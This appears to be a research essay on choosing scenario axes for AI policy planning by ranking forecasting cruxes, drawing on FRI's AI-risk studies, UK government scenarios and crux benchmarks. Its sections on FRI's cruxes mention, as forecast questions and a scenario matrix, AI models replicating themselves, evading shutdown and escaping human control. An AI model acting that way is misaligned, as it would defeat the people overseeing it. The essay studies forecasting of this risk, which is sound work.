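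The large question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, partly because governments and the public had started to take the risk more seriously. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

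Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes in forum discussions and video calls. FRI turned the most promising ones into 33 questions, and participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each. FRI also asked them to spend an hour on each of four more questions, some of which were new versions of the first 33. All but one of the questions had to resolve by about 2030.

The table shows eight of the questions. The first two columns of figures give the median share of uncertainty that an answer would remove for members of each group. The last column gives the median share of disagreement an answer would remove across all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend.

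| Question, by 2030 unless stated | Concerned | Skeptics | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will evaluators find that AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
| Will two major powers be in a declared war for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk from AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
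| Will the US economy grow by at least 4% a year on average? | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| Will top superforecasters think that a technology capable of causing extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100? | 0.00% | 0.45% | 0.00% |
| Will experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem? | 1.51% | 0.01% | −1.95% |
| Will world output rise 15% above its previous peak in one year, by 2070? | 8.93% | 0.02% | −5.34% |
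| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 2.43% | 0.00% | −10.33% |

The two groups had different cruxes. Concerned participants would learn most from questions about alignment, while skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of harmful behaviour. Each group's best question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Several popular topics, including economic growth up to 2030, made no difference to the median member of either group.

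The choice of score also affects which question an analyst would pick. The question about a 15% jump in world output would most inform the concerned group, but it would be a poor choice for reducing the disagreement because it would probably increase it. Some participants thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

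### How much of the disagreement the best crux explained

The best question for narrowing the gap was the one about evaluators, which named ARC Evals (now METR), an organisation that tests whether AI models have dangerous capabilities. In one of its two versions, it was the best question for 49 of the 121 pairs. The next question was best for only seven pairs.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

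| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| After a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| After a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The geometric mean of their odds gives a combined 22% chance of a yes. Weighting the two possible gaps by this chance gives an average of about 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 points and 5.35%, apparently because they applied the percentage from their logarithmic measure to the gap in points. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

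Unlike the experts in the first example, Blake and Yael disagree about what C would mean. Evidence of dangerous capabilities would make Yael more worried but hardly affect Blake, so it would widen the gap between them. Nearly all the expected narrowing comes from the case where no such evidence is found and Yael becomes somewhat less worried.

The narrowing also depends on how FRI combines the two probabilities. By Yael's own estimates, her forecast should stay the same on average, so she has no reason to expect the gap to narrow. It narrows only because FRI also counts Blake's lower probability of a yes. Good news has the opposite effect. Riley, a concerned participant, gives a 20% chance that the alignment researchers will halve their estimates, a change that would lower Riley's forecast from 30% to 15%. Claire, a skeptic, gives this a 1% chance and wouldn't change her forecast either way.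 Including her estimate lowers the combined probability of the good news, so the expected gap widens.

This may be why FRI's ranking puts so many warning signs at the top and so many reassuring events at the bottom. The skeptics usually thought both kinds of event were less likely than the concerned group did. I would therefore check the forecasts behind a high VOD, since the score doesn't by itself show that both sides would change their minds.

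Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why the cruxes explained so little. Events before 2030 can reveal only a limited amount about the period up to 2100, the skeptics' forecasts were too low to move far on average, and the project may have missed better questions. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that people often disagree because they see the world differently. If so, a shared list of questions may not include what either side bases its forecast on.

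Timing beyond 2030 looks like a more important source of disagreement. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (median probabilities of 90% for skeptics and 88% for the concerned). But the median date they gave for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the skeptics. The groups gave fairly similar chances of a severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the skeptics. FRI needed questions that it could settle soon, but a scenario team doesn't, so it could use how quickly AI gains power as an axis.

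The sample was small, so Rosenberg and colleagues checked the value-of-information (VOI) rankings by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 from the same participants. The concerned group's top two questions nearly always stayed near the top. Among skeptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the samples, but the order of many lower-ranked questions was mostly noise.

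### Interviews and conditional trees

FRI's other study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), aimed to find better questions rather than to explain a disagreement. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked interviewees for events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would significantly change their forecasts of AI-related extinction by 2100. An event also counted if it would be that likely only after an earlier one had happened, so the answers formed a tree.

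The team turned these events into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecasts. The team then ranked the questions by VOI. To see whether the interviews were worth the effort, it compared 13 of the questions with the 10 most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platform (p = 0.025). The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet with an ineffectual response. Knowing the answer would remove an average of 6.34% of a superforecaster's uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. The interviews also produced more questions about alignment and concrete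 harms, and fewer about how fast AI would advance.

This is decent evidence that asking experts for cruxes works better than picking popular questions. But the platforms weren't trying to find questions informative about extinction, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, so they were easy to beat. A workshop group asked to list the main uncertainties about extinction would be harder to beat.

The winning question also shows a weakness of the score, which is that a question can score well because it is close to the outcome being forecast. Large-scale deaths that nobody manages to stop are already part of the way to extinction, so they would be expected to change a forecast of it. The most informative question possible is whether extinction itself will happen, which would be useless as an axis. A scenario team would have to decide how close to the outcome a crux may be.

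McCaslin and colleagues combined the best questions into aggregate trees for experts and for superforecasters. A path through such a tree is a sequence of events, so it is closer to a scenario than a ranked list is. They concede that the process took a lot of work, and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview, or using language models or a crowd for part of the job. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, hosts 10 questions from the study in its series *Conditional Trees* (2024), where anyone can add forecasts until the questions resolve.

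### From ranked questions to axes

FRI's adversarial collaboration can show what the fifth step would involve. The two questions that removed the largest share of disagreement are the short and long versions of the question about evaluators, so a scenario team that chose both would get the same axis twice. The next question, whether an AI system will be able to control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from written instructions, removed 2.81% of the disagreement for the median pair.

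| | Robots can assemble the car | Robots can't |
|---|---|---|
| **AI can replicate and evade shutdown** | AI systems can escape control and act in the physical world | AI systems can spread online but need people for physical work |
| **AI can't** | Capable robots work under human control | AI stays under control and mostly on screens |

This pair of axes is reasonable because some skeptics argued that AI would need strong physical abilities to cause severe harm. But if the team had ranked the questions by VOD itself instead of the share of disagreement removed, the second axis would have been whether AI systems suddenly become a hundred times more efficient. That question overlaps much more with the first, because both are about AI getting out of control.

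Scores for single questions don't show such overlaps. FRI didn't ask for forecasts that assumed several answers at once, so the shares of disagreement can't simply be added. To choose two axes properly, analysts would have to ask how much a second crux adds once people know the answer to the first.

Some cruxes also need rewording. The alignment researchers' opinions are a sign of progress on alignment or better news about the risk, so a scenario in which they change their minds for no stated reason would be of little use. The team would have to ask what could change the researchers' minds and use that as the axis. The question about evaluators has a similar problem, because a "no" could mean either that AI models lack the capabilities or that nobody has tested for them properly.

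Rosenberg and colleagues found that most participants treated the cruxes as signs of the state of AI. When participants said how a new law would change their forecast, for example, they considered what its adoption would reveal. Adoption of a law that reduces risk could therefore raise their forecast of that risk, if they thought governments would pass the law only after a scare. A scenario writer who mistook this correlation for a causal effect would write a story in which regulation makes AI more dangerous.

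A ranking by expected change also gives little weight to unlikely events, even alarming ones. If AI caused two large disasters of increasing size by 2030, the median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. The question still ranked low because skeptics gave these disasters a chance of well under 1%. FRI lists such events separately as "red flags", and a team that wanted extreme scenarios could choose from that list.

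### How the UK government chose its dimensions

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* contains five scenarios built on "critical uncertainties". The office developed the scenarios in 2023 and published the full report in 2025. The office says it drew on desk research and more than 50 experts for a 2023 paper on advanced AI that also discussed possible scenarios.

A later report, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), explains how the team made the first set:

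1. It picked five factors that it considered both highly important and highly uncertain: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; the level and distribution of use; and geopolitics.
2. It gave each factor two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which allowed 2⁵ = 32 combinations.
3. It checked each outcome against the others and removed the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13.
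4. Experts voted for the five combinations that they considered most diverse and informative.
5. The team wrote a full story for each one.

The office describes its method as a hybrid of a workshop and morphological analysis, with contributions from more than 70 experts. It selected the factors by the usual workshop rule, but kept five instead of two. The experts voted only afterwards, to decide which combinations of those factors to use. The office's description mentions neither conditional forecasts nor scores for how much each factor would change anyone's view.

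For the 2026 set, the team reviewed the five factors and decided they still captured the main uncertainties, although AI had changed a great deal in three years. After comments from peer reviewers, the team separated labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects jobs. It also moved constraints, such as a shortage of computing power, under capability and renamed several factors. The six factors, each on a scale from 1 to 5, are now capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation.

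The office calls all six factors "axes", but capability organises the scenarios more than the others do. The five scenarios fall into three groups, based on whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. The other factors separate scenarios within a group. For example, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both score 1 on capability, but "Slow Burn" scores 3 on distribution and 4 on security, while "Open Frontier" scores 5 and 2.

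The team also linked some factors, generally assuming that more capable AI would lead to wider adoption. It acknowledged that the opposite could happen if laws, costs or public distrust held adoption back. A department that cares about this possibility would have to write its own variant.

Some of the office's factors resemble FRI's cruxes. Its security factor includes whether AI systems evade human control, and its global cooperation factor includes conflict between countries. But labour displacement has no close equivalent among FRI's questions, because FRI asked about existential catastrophe, while the office wanted scenarios for every area of government. An employment ministry that wanted to derive axes from cruxes would have to start from a different large question, such as how many people will be out of work in 2030, and would probably get a different ranking.

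The office also left out UK government policy interventions so that departments could use the scenarios to test their own policies. A crux analysis doesn't separate these interventions from other factors. If experts thought that a UK law would greatly change the outcome, the law could rank near the top, and the team would have to remove it before choosing its axes.

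## Is there good reason to expect crux-derived axes to beat workshop-chosen ones?

There is good reason to expect crux-derived axes to beat workshop-chosen ones only when a decision depends on the outcome the experts are forecasting and analysts pick the cruxes whose answers would change that decision. A limited search found no study that tested the two against each other on an AI problem.

### The argument for cruxes

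People who have thought about AI for years should know which open questions would change their minds, so their cruxes point to the uncertainties that matter to informed people. They can answer separately, so a senior colleague can't talk them out of a crux. Analysts then rank the cruxes with a published formula, which lets others recompute the ranking and compare it with later events.

Asking for cruxes may also produce new ideas. Many of the experts McCaslin and colleagues interviewed said the process made them think in novel ways and come up with material they otherwise wouldn't have. But these are self-reports, and workshop participants might say the same of workshops.

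### Disagreement and decisions

A question can explain why experts disagree and still make no difference to a decision. In the earlier example of two experts, crux C was whether AI systems will be able to evade shutdown. Both experts put the chance of a major disaster at 25% if C holds and 1% if it doesn't. Suppose a government policy would halve the risk in either case, and the government considers the policy's drawbacks as bad as 0.3 percentage points of risk. The policy would remove 12.5 points of risk if C holds and 0.5 points if it doesn't, so it is worth adopting either way. Learning whether C holds would end the experts' disagreement without changing what the government should do.

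The answer does matter at other costs. The table shows how much each expert would expect to gain, in points of risk, from learning the answer before choosing. Crux D was whether two major powers would go to war.

| Cost of the policy | C, expert A | C, expert B | D, expert A | D, expert B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 points | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 15 points | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |

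If adopting the policy has a downside of 3 points, expert A would adopt it without learning more and expect a net gain of 10.1 − 3 = 7.1 points. If she could learn the answer to C first, she would adopt the policy only after a yes and expect 0.8 × (12.5 − 3) = 7.6 points, so the answer is worth 0.5 points. Learning the answer to D is worth nothing to her in this case, because the policy's benefit exceeds its downside whether or not there is a war. Yet by FRI's measure, D was more than twice as informative for her as C. Ranking cruxes by how informative they are about the risk can therefore put the less useful one first.

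Some participants in FRI's adversarial collaboration made a similar point. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) quotes a skeptic who wanted the same policy response to a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying. In European policy, *AI preparedness*, by the think tank CFG, takes a related approach and identifies twenty policy options that, by its own assessment, perform well across all five of its AI scenarios. A government that wanted only these options would not need to know which scenario was coming.

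Scenarios are still useful in such a case, because planners can't tell that a policy works in very different futures until they have considered those futures. But that is no reason to prefer crux-derived axes, since planners could learn the same thing from good workshop-chosen axes.

A better reply is that analysts can change the large question from the risk of disaster to whether a particular policy would be worth its cost, and look for cruxes about that. Workshop groups can make a similar mistake when they rate a factor's impact on an issue rather than on a decision, but the people who will make the decision are often in the room and can point this out.

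Some disagreements are about values rather than facts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, found that disagreement about who is responsible for AI risks was largely normative. For example, whether infrastructure providers should answer for harm caused by several interacting AI systems depends partly on where people think liability should sit, which no forecast can settle. Analysts could ask which rule governments will adopt, but the answer might not change anybody's view of which rule is right.

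### What experts leave out

Experts who share a blind spot won't produce a crux about it. If they all assume that an important development can't happen, none of them will propose it, and they will give it a low score if an interviewer does.

Forecasters have made shared errors about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, made up of superforecasters and domain experts. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, respondents underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. Language models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The tournament asked about these tests, so the results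 are evidence of a shared error rather than a missing question. A shared error would also distort a crux ranking, because the analysts would give little weight to a development that both sides wrongly considered unlikely.

Opposed camps can share assumptions too. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, co-authors who disagree about how radically AI will change the world agree that it will be a normal technology until strong artificial general intelligence arrives. They may be right, but a crux analysis of these two camps probably wouldn't suggest an axis for severe disruption before that point.

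Workshop participants have blind spots as well, and an expert panel probably has fewer about technical matters. The best remedy for both methods is to involve different people. FRI found its interviewees through its funder, its own networks and further referrals, and 13 of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10%. It added three superforecasters to represent less worried people.

Experts may also be wrong about what their own disagreement depends on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*. For each of 59 college basketball games, a model wrote nine forecasts from prepared scouting reports. They compared every pair of forecasts to find the factual questions they differed on. They also gave the model the same reports and asked it to predict these cruxes in advance. Before the game between Iowa State and Kentucky,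 for instance, the model suggested free throws as a crux, but one question its forecasts differed on was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

The predicted and actual cruxes overlapped less than they did after a random shuffle of the two lists. A shuffle shows how much overlap to expect if both lists came from the same source, so the result means the model predicted systematically different cruxes, not that its predictions were worse than random guesses. The predictions may also have been broader, as in the basketball example, which would make matches rarer.

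The finding may not apply to people, and FRI asked its participants for conditional forecasts as well as ideas. But scoring cruxes with those forecasts can't reveal one that nobody nominated. Analysts could reduce the risk of missing cruxes by having experts write out their reasoning separately and then comparing it in pairs, as Reber and colleagues did with the models. They would need quite a few experts, since five of the nine basketball forecasts contained only 61% of the distinct cruxes found in all nine.

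Some causes of disagreement are also hard to turn into a question with a date. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compared the reasoning behind optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about AI. For existential risk, 40% of the points where the reasoning diverged were causal claims and 26% were forecasts. A forecast is easy to turn into a crux with a deadline, but a causal claim, such as that more capable systems tend to seek power, may remain disputed whatever happens by 2030. A workshop group can use such a claim as an axis without working out how to settle it.

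### Whether separate answers avoid group pressure

People who answer alone face less group pressure, but crux analysts don't always question experts separately. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed experts individually, whereas participants in FRI's adversarial collaboration discussed the topic for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two camps hardly moved towards each other, so there is little sign that either put much pressure on the other.

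Participants may still defer to people on their own side. Both groups found a change of mind among their peers highly informative. Jhrosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that a trusted person's change of mind would be a sign of important new evidence, but they can't rule out deference.

The researchers' judgement also affects the result. In the interview study, FRI staff turned the experts' ideas into precise questions, and the interviewer had the final say on the wording. To save the experts' time, five teammates and collaborators then stood in for them and helped cut the list of 75. They turned out to be poor substitutes. As a check, McCaslin and colleagues randomly chose one question for 2030 to keep from those that both the stand-ins and the superforecasters had put in the bottom half. The experts ranked it second of seven, so some of the discarded questions might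 have scored better than those the team kept.

A workshop organiser can get much of the same protection from group pressure by having participants rate the factors privately, so this premise supports private ratings more than it supports cruxes.

### How far analysts can check a ranking

Scored rankings are easier to check than a workshop's choice, and checking them has already exposed weaknesses. In the interview study, McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between individual questions after correcting for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would prevent large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. It removed 3.55% of their uncertainty on average, but one respondent scored it at 25% and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. That outlier gave the event a 0.5% chance and said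 it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%.

McCaslin and colleagues defend using the average because one unusual answer in a small sample may represent a real faction in a larger population. This is reasonable for finding ideas, but a planner who wanted a stable ranking would need many more respondents.

Researchers can also test cruxes against events. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) had eight language models propose a crux for each of 293 questions on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. They then measured how far the market price moved around the time each crux resolved. The average movement was 0.016 bits of information for the best model's cruxes, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen time and 0.129 for the largest move identified in hindsight. Other models' forecasts also became more accurate when they were given the answers to the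 best model's cruxes.

This approach tests a method for generating cruxes, not an individual crux, because each question gets only one of its two possible answers, and market data can't show what would have happened after the other. It also needs questions that resolve soon. In 2030, FRI can check whether its participants revise their views as they said they would, but not whether their forecasts for 2100 are right.

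Small changes in a crux's wording can greatly change its score. For a question about jewels stolen from the Louvre, one model generated a crux about whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another generated one about whether they would arrest and charge a suspect. The first scored 0.135 bits and the second 0.002, because the market had largely reacted to the arrests before the charges came four days later. A scenario team would treat both as the same axis, so it should score several versions of a crux before rejecting it.

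CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, raises a more basic objection. It argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness, so probabilities aren't always the best tool. In its example, a die has a star on one side and may have stars on three others, so the chance of rolling a star could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6. If an expert could only place the probability of crux C in that same range, its score would be anywhere from about 14% to 29% of her uncertainty. Analysts then couldn't say whether it was better than a crux that scored 20%.

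### Cruxes that go together

Cruxes may depend on one another, in which case some corners of a two-by-two matrix can have little probability. Suppose two cruxes each have a 40% chance of a yes. The table compares the case where they are independent with the case where a yes to one raises the chance of a yes to the other to 90%.

| | Both yes | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
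| Independent | 16% | 24% | 24% | 36% |
| Strongly linked | 36% | 4% | 4% | 56% |

With the linked pair, a team would write two of its four stories about futures that together have only an 8% chance of happening. Workshop axes can have the same problem, but cruxes may be more prone to it because analysts choose them all for their connection to a single outcome. Jhrosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how strongly their cruxes are correlated.

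In the interview study, seven superforecasters estimated the probability of all 16 combinations of answers to four cruxes, and the risk of extinction in each. On average, they gave a 2.82% chance that both extinction-level pathogens would become feasible and AI would cause mass deaths without an effective response. In that case, their estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.94% to 6.21%. A team might well want to write about this combination despite its low probability, because it is so alarming.

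Such a survey deals with overlapping cruxes, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra crux, so experts could judge only a short list this way. McCaslin and colleagues considered the task too laborious to give to their domain experts.

### Axes that users didn't choose

An education minister who receives two axes from a panel of forecasters may ignore them, especially if they concern extinction. People who choose their own axes have at least discussed why those axes matter. The experiments described earlier show that ready-made scenarios can influence people's choices, but they didn't test whether people neglect axes that others chose.

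One solution is a hybrid in which experts rank perhaps ten cruxes and a workshop of users picks two. The analysts would first remove duplicates and cruxes that are too close to the outcome. The users could then reject cruxes that don't affect their decisions and add factors that the experts missed. Users might also pick the most familiar cruxes and lose the benefit of the ranking, so the organiser should record why they passed over any highly ranked crux.

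The order can also be reversed, with workshop participants nominating factors and experts scoring the ten most promising. Finding experts to do the scoring would be difficult, since those in the interview study were much less willing to score questions than to suggest them.

In a third version, planners keep the workshop's axes and use forecasting questions to track events. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to develop clusters of questions whose answers give early signs of which scenario is emerging. Cruxes seem well suited to this because they have deadlines and clear answers, and planners could use them this way even if they made poor axes.

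### What carries over from research on other methods

Crux analysis shares features with cross-impact balance (CIB), Delphi and scenario discovery, but it lacks some of the features that explain their results.

| Method | What crux analysis shares with it | What crux analysis lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIB | Experts judge one relationship at a time and leave a record | Judgements of how factors affect one another, and a rule for combining them |
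| Delphi | Experts give individual numerical answers, which others can analyse | Repeated rounds of anonymous feedback as a fixed part of the method |
| Scenario discovery | Analysts look for the conditions that best separate one outcome from another | A simulation model with thousands of runs, and usually a specific policy to test |

The consistency results for CIB don't apply to crux-derived axes, because they come from CIB's rule for combining states. The findings on traceability are more relevant. Using CIB produced a full record that outsiders could barely follow, and a table of conditional probabilities may be just as hard for a minister to read.

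The experiments on Delphi suggest that private judgements can improve accuracy over ordinary discussion, though their advantage over a well-run nominal group is doubtful. Choosing axes, however, is a different task from estimating a quantity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that adversarial collaboration may resolve disagreements that Delphi could not. FRI's collaboration gives little support for this, since most of the gap between its two camps remained.

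Scenario discovery is the method most similar to crux analysis. In both, analysts start from an outcome and search for a few conditions that are most informative about it. Experts in one study thought that model-based scenarios were more useful for choosing between options, but those scenarios included detailed numbers about trade-offs, which a crux analysis doesn't supply. The warnings about scenario discovery apply more readily to crux analysis. The dimensions can change with the outcome or threshold, as the cruxes did with the cost of the policy, and the search can't find a condition that nobody included.

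Most of the comparative research also concerns energy, water and climate, where planners have decades of data and often an accepted model. AI experts have neither for questions such as loss of control. Structured judgement is therefore more attractive, because there are fewer alternatives, but also less reliable.

### A fair test

McCaslin and colleagues made the closest comparison in AI to a head-to-head test, and found that questions from their interviews were more informative than popular questions from forecasting platforms. But their comparison involved no workshop or scenarios, and it used the same score that the interviewers were trying to maximise. Using that score to compare cruxes with workshop-chosen axes would favour cruxes, much as CIB's consistency score favours CIB.

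Researchers could run a fairer test in six steps:

1. They compile a single list of about 30 factors from interviews and brainstorming, with the same definitions and states for everyone.
2. They recruit AI experts from one pool, divide them into groups of five, and randomly assign each group to a workshop or a crux analysis. Both get the same amount of time to choose two axes from the list.
3. They use the same rule to fill in the remaining factors for every set, such as a CIB matrix from a separate panel.
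4. The same writers turn each set into four scenarios of equal length, without knowing where the axes came from.
5. Raters who also don't know the source score the scenarios for coherence, diversity and relevance.
6. Each set goes to a different group of policymakers, who divide a budget between possible AI policies. The researchers then calculate how well each budget performs across a range of futures written by people outside the experiment.

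The costs of the policies in the sixth step need to depend on which future occurs. If the policies all resembled the one that cost 0.3 points, both sets of policymakers would make the same choices however good their axes were.

A third set of groups should receive two axes drawn at random from the list. If their policymakers did as well as the others, the choice of axes would matter less than having four different scenarios to think about. The researchers could also let some policymakers choose their own axes, to see whether choosing them makes a difference.

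For a test with 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the number of groups needed for each method is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}=\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the difference between the methods in standard deviations. A more exact calculation gives the following figures for two methods, with five experts in each group.

| Size of the effect | Groups per method | Experts in total |
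|---|---|---|
| Large (0.8) | 26 | 260 |
| Medium (0.5) | 64 | 640 |
| Small (0.2) | 394 | 3,940 |

Detecting a medium effect would also require 128 groups of policymakers and 512 scenarios. The crux half of the experiment alone would take 1,600 hours of expert time if each expert spent ten minutes on each of 30 factors. By comparison, FRI's two studies involved 22 participants and 24 interviewees.

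Researchers could save money by giving policymakers one-page summaries instead of full stories, or by designing the first trial to detect only a large effect. Running only one workshop and one crux analysis, then giving each set of scenarios to 64 groups of policymakers, would also save money, but it would compare two sets of scenarios rather than two methods.

They could also run a pilot with simulated experts, as Ross and Ross did for their CIB workshop. Ross and Ross required their simulated panel to agree on every item, but a crux analysis would need each simulated expert's own forecasts. The pilot would cost very little and could reveal unclear factors or a decision task that is too easy before the researchers asked hundreds of people for their time.
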